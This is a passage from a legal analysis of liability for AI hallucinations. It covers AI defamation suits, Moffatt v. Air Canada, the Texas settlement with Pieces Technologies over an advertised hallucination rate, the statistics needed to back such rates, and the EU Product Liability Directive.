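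How much the developer can be expected to do depends on what the complaint identified. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had sued Meta over a similar falsehood about six months before he sued Google, so his letters could have named the claim about the Capitol riot. They probably could not have named the claim about the Nashville shooting if the models first invented it in October. For that claim, Starbuck has to argue more broadly that Google knew its models tended to invent crimes about him and should have checked every accusation against him. This is a reasonable demand after several different inventions, but it takes more work than blocking one claim.

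### Volokh's argument and the replies to it

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues for such a duty, which he calls "notice and blocking". A developer cannot foresee every false accusation, but once somebody has shown it that its model is producing a particular one, it can be expected to block that statement, for instance by filtering the model's output. If it does nothing and the model repeats the accusation, the developer is knowingly publishing a false statement, and even a public figure could then prove actual malice.

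One reply is that filters can miss paraphrases. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that a model generally composes new text instead of copying a stored passage, and may make up something different each time. An older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he writes about them. OpenAI had no false article to delete. The outputs described in Starbuck's complaint also vary. In one he spoke to a crowd before the riot, in another he stood in a doorway of the Capitol, and the names of his supposed accusers kept changing.

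This is a good objection to filters that match exact wording. A developer could instead use a second model to check whether a draft answer makes the same accusation in other words, or it could withhold any criminal accusation against the person unless a real source supports it. Neither method will catch every false accusation, but negligence law does not require that.

Blocking the person's name would stop every paraphrase of the false claim that uses the name, but it would also stop every true statement that uses it. Voters could not ask the model about a politician's record, and the model could not name other people who share the name. A narrower fix can be difficult. Keene, for example, objects to being called a "kingpin" and a gun dealer as well as to the life sentence, so a developer would have to check each detail of his criminal history.

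People can also abuse the complaint process. A fraudster could report a true account of his conviction as a hallucination, and a developer that feared a lawsuit might remove it without checking. Developers can guard against this by asking for the prompt, the answer, the date and some evidence that the statement is false. Complaints are easier to check when the model invented a source, because an employee can quickly find out whether a newspaper published the article the model cited. Wolf River's claim would also have been easy to check, since lawsuits by an attorney general are normally public.

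A legislature could write these requirements and a deadline into a statute. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers to let courts apply general legal principles to new technology, partly because early legislation can lock in early designs. A rule requiring word filters, for example, would have been poorly suited to stopping the falsehoods about Starbuck.

### Measuring a correction

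Three figures would help a court to judge a developer's response:

- the time from complaint to correction;
- the share of varied prompts that still produce the falsehood;
- the share of true answers about the person that the fix has removed.

The first depends on the date from which a court counts. If it counts from Starbuck's post of 13 December 2023, Google had 20 months before the first of the 22 statements. If it counts from the lawyers' letter of 31 July 2025, Google had 14 days before the first and 78 days before the last. A careful developer might need more than 14 days to build and test a fix, so Starbuck's case is probably stronger for the accusations of sexual assault that appeared in October than for those of mid-August, provided the letters mentioned them. A court would also have to ask which products the developer corrected. Anyone can download Gemma, so a filter on Google's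 own service would not reach copies running elsewhere.

The second figure needs a denominator. Starbuck's complaint lists 22 false statements but not how many conversations it took to obtain them. An expert could write 500 prompts that users might type, from "Who is he?" to questions about a criminal record, and run each in a new conversation. A grader would count the answers that contain the falsehood in any wording. The expert would also ask 200 questions about well-documented facts of the person's life, then repeat both sets after the fix. The engineers who build the fix should not see the prompts, or they could block those prompts and little else.

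The table compares three possible fixes. All its numbers are illustrative.

| | Before | Exact-wording filter | Name block | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from complaint to fix | – | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Prompts producing the falsehood, of 500 | 150 (30%) | 60 (12%) | 0 (0%) | 10 (2%) |
| True answers, of 200 | 180 | 178 | 0 | 171 |
| Share of true answers lost | – | 1% | 100% | 5% |

The name block looks best if the court counts only false answers, and the exact-wording filter looks best if it counts only true ones. With these numbers, a reasonable developer might block the name for three weeks while it built the source check, then remove the block. Keeping the wording filter permanently would be harder to defend, because the source check cuts false answers from 60 to 10 while losing seven true ones. The prompts should also reflect what people ask. If the remaining 2% all come from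 leading questions that almost nobody types, the fix works better in ordinary use than that figure suggests.

The developer should repeat the test whenever it updates the model, since an update can undo a fix. The life sentence that reappeared in Keene's overview after 384 days could mean that Google never corrected the error, or that a later change undid the correction. Dated test results would show which happened. If Google had corrected the error and then stopped testing, Keene would have evidence of carelessness but would find it harder to prove that anyone knew the falsehood had returned.

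## Moffatt v. Air Canada: care by a business that deploys a chatbot

OpenAI and Google were defending their own models, but many businesses that offer a chatbot bought the technology from someone else. Their customers mainly ask about matters the business itself decides, such as prices and refunds. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a wrong answer to such a question. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, although neither side had given it evidence of how the airline built or tested the chatbot.

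### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the date of the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it would not consider requests for the reduced rate after the trip.

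Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

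Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The ticket prices and taxes he lists give a difference of $670.88, so his two arithmetic errors cost Moffatt $20.

### The elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements on which somebody relies and loses by it. A claimant has to prove five things:

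- the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care;
- the defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- the defendant made it negligently;
- the claimant reasonably relied on it;
- the reliance caused a loss.

The duty of care often does not cover purely financial losses, but Rivers found that the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer gave rise to a duty. Wong observes in *Chatbots duty of care* that Rivers cited no authority for this, and that *Moffatt* seems to be the only decision that directly addresses the question.

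Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contractual terms for its flights, but never submitted the relevant part.

Air Canada's better argument was that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The reply gave a form and a deadline, which was all Moffatt needed to act. The link might have helped the airline if the reply had been vague, because a customer would then have had a reason to look further. If a link to the correct page were enough, a business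 could excuse almost any false answer by adding one.

Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was also more reasonable than Riehl's in *Walters*. Riehl had the real complaint in front of him and knew the man it supposedly accused, whereas Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own rules. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the lawyer Barry Sookman doubts that the result would be the same if a customer knew that the answer came from an AI system and that such systems can be unreliable.

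### A finding of carelessness without evidence of procedures

Rivers found in a single sentence that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Moffatt bore the burden of proof, and he had a screenshot of the false statement but no evidence about the airline's procedures. The claimant in *Walters* also lacked evidence about the company's procedures, and he lost. The cases differ partly because OpenAI brought an expert to describe its efforts to reduce errors, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot. The airline had also written both the policy and the web page, so the chatbot's contradiction of them is some evidence that nobody had checked its answers against them.

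Even so, the reasoning comes close to strict liability. It leaves open whether Air Canada would still have been liable if it had shown that it tested the chatbot on hundreds of policy questions and corrected every error it found.

The chatbot was probably not a language model. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the airline developed it before generative AI was available. If it chose from prepared answers, somebody had written the misleading sentence or failed to change it, and anyone who asked the chatbot that question would have seen the mistake. A language model might answer the same question correctly nineteen times and wrongly the twentieth, so a developer or deployer could test it sensibly and still miss the error. The decision is therefore better evidence of how courts may treat duty and reliance than of how much testing a language model needs.

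The decision also has little formal weight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 under British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*, and it has acknowledged in another case that its earlier decisions are not binding.

### The UK statement on false answers

The legal statement that Lavy and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, published on 7 July 2026, is not binding either, but it may influence judges. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English courts have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is also head of civil justice in England and Wales.

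The taskforce would probably agree with Rivers that the statement was the airline's own, but it requires more proof of carelessness than he did. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, it would look for careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, instead of judging the output itself. Under that approach, Moffatt's screenshot would prove that the statement was false, but Moffatt would still need evidence of what the airline had done or failed to do.

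The defendant usually holds that evidence. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that parties consider early how to preserve audit logs, testing documents, and model cards (developers' descriptions of their models). When a defendant's breach has made the facts hard to prove, English courts can judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically, as Mandagere explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). Rivers did something similar when he calculated the damages. Air Canada knew its bereavement fare but offered no figure, so he inferred that its evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

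A disclaimer could change the result. A&O Shearman reports that a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and disclaims having reviewed it, although the provider may still imply something about how it developed and tested the tool. Wong thinks there must be a limit to what a disclaimer can do. He argues that it would be odd for a general disclaimer to remove the duty of a person who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee. An airline would have particular difficulty relying on a disclaimer, because it offers the chatbot so that customers can find out its rules without telephoning.

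### Narrow tools and general-purpose models

A customer-service chatbot is one of the narrow applications that the taskforce contrasts with general-purpose models, and its narrow purpose leaves the businesses behind it more exposed to liability. An airline can foresee questions about refunds, and so can a specialist supplier that builds its chatbot. A&O Shearman describes such application developers as a "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to the businesses they supply without being able to recover the money from the model's developer.

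The supplier may also take on more responsibility by maintaining its product. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has previously sent out updates to deal with risks. A supplier that stops sending updates risks breaching a duty it may owe anyway and leaves more people exposed to errors, even though the taskforce's view seems to penalise suppliers for fixing mistakes.

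Some defendants can be liable even after taking every reasonable step. A British hospital trust, for example, owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so it could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought. A low measured error rate would not protect the trust from the patient's claim, though test results could help it recover money from the tool's developer.

### Careless use, and careless failure to use

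The statement's examples of carelessness by professionals include failing to investigate an AI system before using it for clients, failing to test whether it suits the task, and using its output unchecked, as when a barrister's filing cites invented cases. Mandagere adds that telling the client about the AI does not excuse a lack of care in using it. Courts would ask what system the professional deployed and tested, whether the professional took reasonable steps to select it, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. They would treat industry guidance as a "useful yardstick". The claim may fail if even a reasonable programmer would have found the system's failure hard to predict.

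The taskforce's examples of careless failure to use AI include an auditor who does not use it to look for fraud among more similar transactions than people could realistically review one by one. They also include a solicitor who never advises a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) point out in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* that professions differ in their resources and in how far they have adopted AI, so it is unclear how this standard will develop.

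A court would need error rates for the work done with and without the tool to decide such a claim, and the same comparison is useful for an airline. If its telephone staff answer 5% of policy questions wrongly and its chatbot 2%, the chatbot's errors alone do not make it careless to replace the staff's answers with the chatbot's. The airline could still be negligent for leaving out a cheap correction that would have lowered the chatbot's error rate further.

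### What a deployer could measure before launch

A narrow chatbot is also easier to test because the business already has the right answers. Before launch, the business could run an acceptance test, in which a buyer checks that a system is good enough to put into service.

The testers should base their questions on the business's own policies. An airline's page on bereavement travel, for example, has rules about who counts as immediate family, what proof the airline requires and when a passenger has to apply. For each rule, the testers would write several questions in the words a customer might use. They should include questions with a mistaken premise, such as "I flew last week, so how do I claim the discount?", and questions that depend on two rules at once. The employee in charge of each policy would write the expected answers. If the chatbot uses a language model, the testers should ask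 every question several times, each in a new conversation. They also need enough questions to support the rate they report, an issue that also arises in the Pieces Technologies case.

A grader would then compare each answer with the source page and record whether it agrees with the page, contradicts it, adds something the page does not support, or refers the customer to staff. An answer that contradicts the page is wrong even if it links to it. The grader should also fail an answer that is true but leaves out an important condition, such as a deadline, because a misleading statement is enough for negligent misrepresentation.

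A chatbot's answer can match the airline's page and still mislead customers if the page is out of date. The airline should therefore check its pages against each other and against its tariff before it tests the chatbot.

Some errors also cost the customer more than others. The table compares two versions of an airline chatbot on the same 1,000 questions. The figures are illustrative, except for the $650, which is roughly what Moffatt lost.

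| Subject of the question | Customer's loss from a wrong answer | Version A: wrong answers | Version B: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport facilities | $5 | 6 | 24 |
| Baggage fees | $60 | 6 | 14 |
| Refunds and special fares | $650 | 8 | 2 |
| All subjects | – | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| Total loss if every customer relied on the answer | – | $5,590 | $2,260 |

Version A makes half as many errors, but they would cost customers about two and a half times as much.

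These figures can go into the Hand formula. Suppose customers ask 100,000 questions a year in the same proportions, and one in five of those who get a wrong answer acts on it and suffers the loss. Version A would then cost customers $111,800 a year and version B $45,200, so B would prevent $66,600 in losses. If B refers 6,000 more questions a year to staff, at $6 each, the extra burden is $36,000. Because this is less than the losses prevented, a business taking reasonable care would choose B over A.

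A better precaution than changing versions may be to keep version A but have it show the exact text of the policy page whenever a customer asks about refunds or special fares. If that prevented all errors on those questions, the expected loss would fall from $111,800 to $7,800 a year, well below version B's. The airline would have to test how reliably the chatbot recognises such questions and whether customers understand the policy's wording. Still, a tribunal could reasonably ask why an airline had let a chatbot rephrase the rules where mistakes cost the most.

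The weights should reflect the customer's loss, not the airline's. If the chatbot wrongly denies that a discount exists, the customer pays the full fare and the airline gains. The customer may never find out, in which case the error will not appear in complaints to the airline. Moffatt discovered the mistake only because the chatbot promised money that the airline then refused to pay.

The business should repeat the test whenever the model or a policy changes and compare the results question by question, because new errors can appear without changing the overall error rate. If version B makes 40 errors before an update and 40 after it, but 25 of the later errors are new, the rate is still 4%. Customers would now get wrong answers to 25 questions that the chatbot used to answer correctly, possibly including several about refunds.

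### Accuracy thresholds in contracts and insurance

A business that buys a chatbot could write a required test result into the contract. Hughes-Williams and Brain give an accuracy threshold as an example, though they cite no contract that has one. Such a clause creates a stricter obligation than negligence does, because a supplier that misses the figure is in breach however careful it was. It would also give the airline a way to recover money it had paid to customers.

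The clause would have to specify the questions, the grader, the model version and the denominator. Even then, a single figure could select the wrong product. A threshold of 97% accuracy would accept version A and reject version B, although B does customers less harm. A separate threshold for answers about refunds and special fares would avoid this. Passengers are not parties to the contract, so meeting the threshold would not defeat a claim like Moffatt's, but it could be evidence of care if the threshold was sensible.

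Insurers could also demand a measured error rate, but many are excluding AI from coverage instead. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market split over coverage, with no clear standard yet and a risk of disputes where a policy does not mention AI. Hughes-Williams and Brain expect underwriters to look closely at how professional firms govern and audit their use of AI.

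## Pieces Technologies: what it takes to back a published hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general, who alleged that the figure was probably wrong. The case differs from the lawsuits so far, none of which depended on a hallucination rate that the defendant had published. To support a rate that low, somebody would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

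### The Texas settlement

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to a press release on the settlement from the Texas Attorney General's Office (2024). The office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived those hospitals. In the release, the office gave neither its own hallucination rate nor the number of summaries anyone had checked.

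Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal that it "accurately set forth its hallucination rate", and it complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement.

The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a signed promise that ends an investigation without a trial. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it is calculated or use an independent auditor. It must also tell customers how to use its products and how those products could cause harm, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports. These duties last five years, but the state can release Pieces after one year if the company asks. Pieces paid no penalty. The Texas consumer-protection statute allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas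 Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

The duty to explain the calculation would have been useful a year earlier. In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave its severe hallucination rate as "less than 0.1%" in the text and "<.001" in the summary, both of which mean less than 1 in 1,000. The later figure, 0.001%, is 100 times smaller, but it has the same digits as "<.001" with a percent sign added. A hospital that saw only those two figures could not have known whether the rate had improved or the percent sign was a mistake. The matching digits may be a coincidence, since the company also said that its error rate was improving rapidly and would soon be below one in a million summaries.

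### Why an advertised rate matters in negligence

Texas acted under a law against deceptive trade practices, which concerns what a company tells its customers. No court decided whether Pieces had taken reasonable care. An advertised hallucination rate can be true or false regardless of how carefully the company built its software.

The advertised rate could still be important evidence if a wrong summary injured a patient. Because the injury would be physical, the patient would have less trouble establishing a duty of care than someone who lost only money. The main dispute would probably be whether the hospital should have checked the summary, which depends on how often it had reason to expect errors.

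Suppose it costs $5 for a doctor to check a summary against the record, and an uncaught severe hallucination causes $20,000 of harm on average. At 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 summaries, the check prevents 20 cents of expected harm, so the Hand formula does not require the check. At 1 in 1,000, it prevents $20, and the hospital should check every summary. A hospital that believed the advertised figure might therefore have reasonably skipped the checks, even if the true rate made them necessary.

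The patient would then have a stronger argument against the vendor. A company that publishes an error rate for hospital software can foresee that hospitals will use the rate to decide how much of the software's output to check. Publishing the rate without an adequate basis could itself be careless. Pieces said in 2023 that it guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract, so a hospital might have its own claim without having to prove carelessness.

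### How many summaries someone has to check

Let p be the true share of summaries that contain a severe hallucination. If a reviewer checks n summaries chosen at random, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

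p ≈ 3/n

A review that finds no hallucinations in 300 summaries therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. The table gives the number of summaries needed to support other claims. Its hours assume five minutes per summary and a reviewer who misses nothing.

| Claimed rate is below | Clean summaries needed | Hours of review | Summaries needed if reviewers catch half the errors |
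|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 | 6,000,000 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 25,000 hours is just over a year's work for twelve people. Five minutes per summary may also be optimistic. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours. Looking only for severe errors should be quicker than labelling every error, but the reviewer still has to read the patient's record.

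A vendor whose claim is true could easily fail this test. If the real rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised maximum, a review of 300,000 summaries would find no severe errors only 22% of the time. One severe error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the vendor would then need to review roughly 474,000 summaries without a second error.

Challenging the claim takes much less work than supporting it. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 summaries would contain at least one severe hallucination 95% of the time. At the advertised rate, that would happen only 3% of the time. A regulator or an injured patient's expert could therefore cast serious doubt on the figure with 250 hours of review, a hundredth of the time the company would need to support it.

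The 3/n rule also assumes that the summaries are independent. By August 2023 Pieces had generated over a million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 per patient. If the software wrongly records an allergy on Monday, it may well repeat it on Tuesday, so summaries of the same patient's stay can't be counted as separate tests. Reviewing one summary per patient would avoid this problem, but even if a review of all 72,000 patients had found no hallucinations, it could not have supported a rate below 1 in 24,000.

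By September 2024 the company had generated 5.4 million summaries, but generating summaries doesn't test them, and a lack of complaints from busy doctors is weak evidence that they contained no errors. If the advertised rate was right and was measured per summary, up to 54 summaries contained a severe hallucination, compared with 5,400 at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

### When reviewers miss errors

If reviewers catch only a share s of the severe errors, they will see errors at a rate of s × p instead of p. The bound becomes

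p ≈ 3/(s × n)

If reviewers catch 80% of hallucinations, backing a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 375,000 clean summaries, or 31,250 hours of review. If they catch half, it takes 600,000 summaries and 50,000 hours.

Participants in a workshop held by the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, warned that even experienced reviewers may miss hallucinations (*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*). So when reviewers report no errors, the summaries may be good, or the reviewers may have been careless and missed the errors.

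The vendor can estimate s by planting known errors. If it inserts a severe error into each of 200 summaries and mixes these with the others, reviewers who find 160 of the errors are catching about 80%. The planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones, so a slightly wrong drug dose is a better test than a pregnancy in an elderly man's summary.

Having a second person read every summary costs more. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors, and whose misses are unrelated, together catch 96%. The vendor would then need 312,500 summaries and 625,000 readings, compared with 375,000 of each with one reviewer per summary. The money is better spent on having more summaries read once, provided the vendor has measured how many errors a single reviewer misses.

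Software can check far more summaries than people can. TORTUS, which makes AI software for writing clinical notes, says it ran an automated detection system on over 130,000 consultations between September and December 2025. If a check of that many notes found no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate would be about 1 in 43,000 if the detector missed nothing, or 1 in 22,000 if it caught only half of them. People would still have to measure what the detector misses, and a detector built on a language model may overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the notes.

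### A clinical study of AI-written notes

The best published comparison is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which reports 18 experiments on notes of primary care consultations, with 25 transcripts in each. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the notes. Two doctors checked every sentence, comparing each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. All of the paper's authors worked for TORTUS.

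The doctors labelled 12,999 sentences in 450 notes:

- 191 sentences (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of these (44%) were "major", meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.
- The notes also left out 1,712 relevant sentences of the 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (17%) were major.

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A company that advertises only a hallucination rate leaves out all of those omissions.

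The 1.47% is also an average over very different set-ups. One experiment used notes written by clinicians, and another asked the model to revise deliberately flawed notes. In a third, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. That experiment produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. A hospital would be buying only one version of the system, so the rate for the version on sale matters more than the average.

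Revising the model's instructions, among other things to have it mark missing information as "unknown", seemed to help. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 over 25 notes, and major omissions from 24 to 10. Rewriting instructions costs very little, so under the Hand formula even a modest benefit would make it a required precaution. However, the drop in hallucinations is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would have at most 1 of the 5 errors about 19% of the time by chance. The fall in omissions is more convincing. With one major hallucination in 25 notes, the upper bound on the new version's major hallucination rate is still about 18% of notes.

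### From sentences to whole notes

A rate per sentence looks much smaller than a rate per note. The notes averaged 28.9 sentences. If every sentence had the same 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the probability that a note contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 ≈ 35%

For major hallucinations, which appeared in 84 of 12,999 sentences, the same calculation gives 17% of notes. So the same software could have hallucinations in 1.47% of its sentences and in about a third of its notes.

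The independence assumption is doubtful, because a confusing consultation may produce several errors in one note. The 191 sentences would affect 64 notes (14%) if they were clustered three to a note, and 191 notes (42%) if each were in a different note. A developer that has labelled the sentences can count the affected notes instead of estimating the number.

Some researchers directly report the share of documents that contain hallucinations. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's clinical summaries and relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential for harm was low. The 42% figure is nearly thirty times the 1.47%, but most of the gap could come from counting different units.

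The same ambiguity affects "less than 1 per 100,000". The attorney general's press release does not say whether Pieces was counting summaries, sentences or something else. If the unit was the sentence and a summary had 30 sentences, the claim would allow a severe hallucination in about 1 summary in 3,300. Over 5.4 million summaries, that is about 1,600 instead of 54. (Question-answering tests have a similar problem with their denominators.)

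Pieces would also have to say whether it counted errors before or after a person corrected the draft. The company described its system as using "human-in-the-loop supervision", so its rate may have included only the errors that remained after correction. Asgari and colleagues counted errors in uncorrected notes. A hospital needs the rate after correction if it is buying corrected summaries, and the rate before correction if its own doctors have to correct them.

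### What counts as a hallucination in a medical note

Doctors' notes normally include conclusions that nobody stated aloud. A patient may describe burning stomach pain and say he takes antacids, and the doctor may write "likely peptic ulcer". A grader that accepts only what the transcript states would mark the same line in an AI-written note as a hallucination.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, used a language model to grade notes from 100 consultations, first under a literal definition of hallucination and then under one that accepts reasonable medical inferences. The average hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, while human annotators put it at 10.4%. The researchers work for Augnito, a company with an interest in the lower figure, and the model and the annotators may have flagged different statements despite their similar averages.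 But the result shows that a company could cut its published rate by almost three quarters by changing only the definition. Requiring companies to disclose what a metric means, as Texas did, would expose such a change.

### Who decides that an error is severe

Pieces advertised a rate for severe hallucinations only, so the figure also depended on how it defined "severe". Definitions of a serious error vary. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it *could* change the diagnosis or treatment. Abridge, another company that makes software for clinical notes, has a stricter test. It calls an unsupported claim major if most clinicians would agree that it would probably harm the patient's care, or that it carries a real chance of substantial harm.

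Asgari and colleagues use "major" in two senses. Their separate scale for harm, borrowed from medical device regulation, uses "major" for the death of one patient or severe injury to several, and reserves its top class, "catastrophic", for deaths or permanent disability among several patients. A note that wrongly says a patient should stop a mild painkiller could be a major error under the first definition but cause only minor harm on this scale. A vendor that used the harm scale could therefore report a far lower rate of "major" errors from the same notes.

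It also matters who grades the errors. At TORTUS, two of the study's authors scored the potential harm of the errors the doctors had found. They were qualified, but they were judging software their employer hoped to sell. Doctors who use the software are less likely to have that conflict, though they may not be a random sample. In a Stanford pilot described in *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes*, an AI system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,274 summaries of hospital stays in 2025, and doctors gave feedback on 100 of them. They reported hallucinations in 2% of those 100, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, but no errors with the potential for severe harm.

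Finding no severe cases in 100 summaries means, by the 3/n rule, that the true rate could be as high as 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. Even that bound may be too low, because the doctors chose which summaries to comment on. They gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the worst summaries may be missing. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators reviewed it and found no risk, TechTarget reports. If that had been the only severe case in a vendor's test, the investigators' review would have reduced the published rate to zero.

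A study at the University of California, San Francisco had a better design for grading severity. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 doctors reviewed AI-written and doctor-written summaries of the same 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. The AI's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the doctors'. The reviewers scored each error from 0 to 7 for potential harm, with 4 or more meaning potential for permanent harm. Six of the AI's errors and five of the doctors' reached that level. When the reviewers scored each summary as a whole, only one AI summary and no doctor's summary did. Scoring whole summaries instead of individual errors therefore lowered the AI's severe error count from six per 100 summaries to one.

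That comparison with doctors is also useful in a negligence case, because a hospital without the software would still have mistakes in its summaries. The count of severe errors suggests the software's summaries and the doctors' were about equally dangerous, but 100 stays are too few to rule out a large difference.

A developer can also achieve a low hallucination rate by making its software less useful. The MHRA's workshop examined SmartGuideline, a tool that answers doctors' questions from official British guidelines. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, which puts the rate below about 0.9%, whereas an ordinary GPT model produced 6 in 80. But SmartGuideline wrongly responded 35 times that it lacked the information to answer, and the GPT model never did. Some participants argued that missing information can be as harmful as false information, especially when the doctor doesn't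 know it is missing.

### A claim that a modest test could support

Suppose outside doctors review 3,000 summaries, one per patient, chosen at random from the current version of the software. They use a written definition of "severe" that the company fixed in advance, find no severe hallucinations, and catch 80% of the planted errors. The company could then advertise a rate below 1 in 800 summaries before correction, and publish the omission rate beside it.

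This is much less impressive than 1 in 100,000, but a hospital could use it. With the earlier figures of $5 for a check and $20,000 for an uncaught error, a rate of 1 in 800 would mean $25 of expected harm per summary, which is more than the cost of a check. The true rate might be much lower, but a careful hospital would have good reason to keep checking its summaries until the company had tested more.

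## The EU Product Liability Directive: the state-of-the-art defence and the available mitigations

In an American court, a patient harmed by a hallucination in a hospital summary would usually have to prove that somebody was careless. Under European product liability law, liability depends instead on whether the software was defective, however careful its maker was. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, the maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Hallucination is so well known that this defence will seldom help a developer. American courts more often consider whether a safer design was feasible, which depends on what mitigations existed and how well they worked.

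### Software as a product

The Directive lists software as a product. It covers products that a business supplies free of charge, including free chatbots, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of the law's publication. A deployer can also count as the manufacturer if it presents the product as its own by putting its name on it.

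The same recital excludes information from the definition of a product, so developers can argue that a chatbot's answers, being information, are not products. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the 1985 law in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

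A developer could compare a chatbot's wrong drug dose to the horseradish column. The claimant would reply that a columnist made the newspaper's mistake, whereas the wrong dose came from software, which is a product. That reply is strongest for a tool built solely to calculate doses, because a wrong dose is then clearly a failure of the software.

The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for these kinds of harm:

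- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

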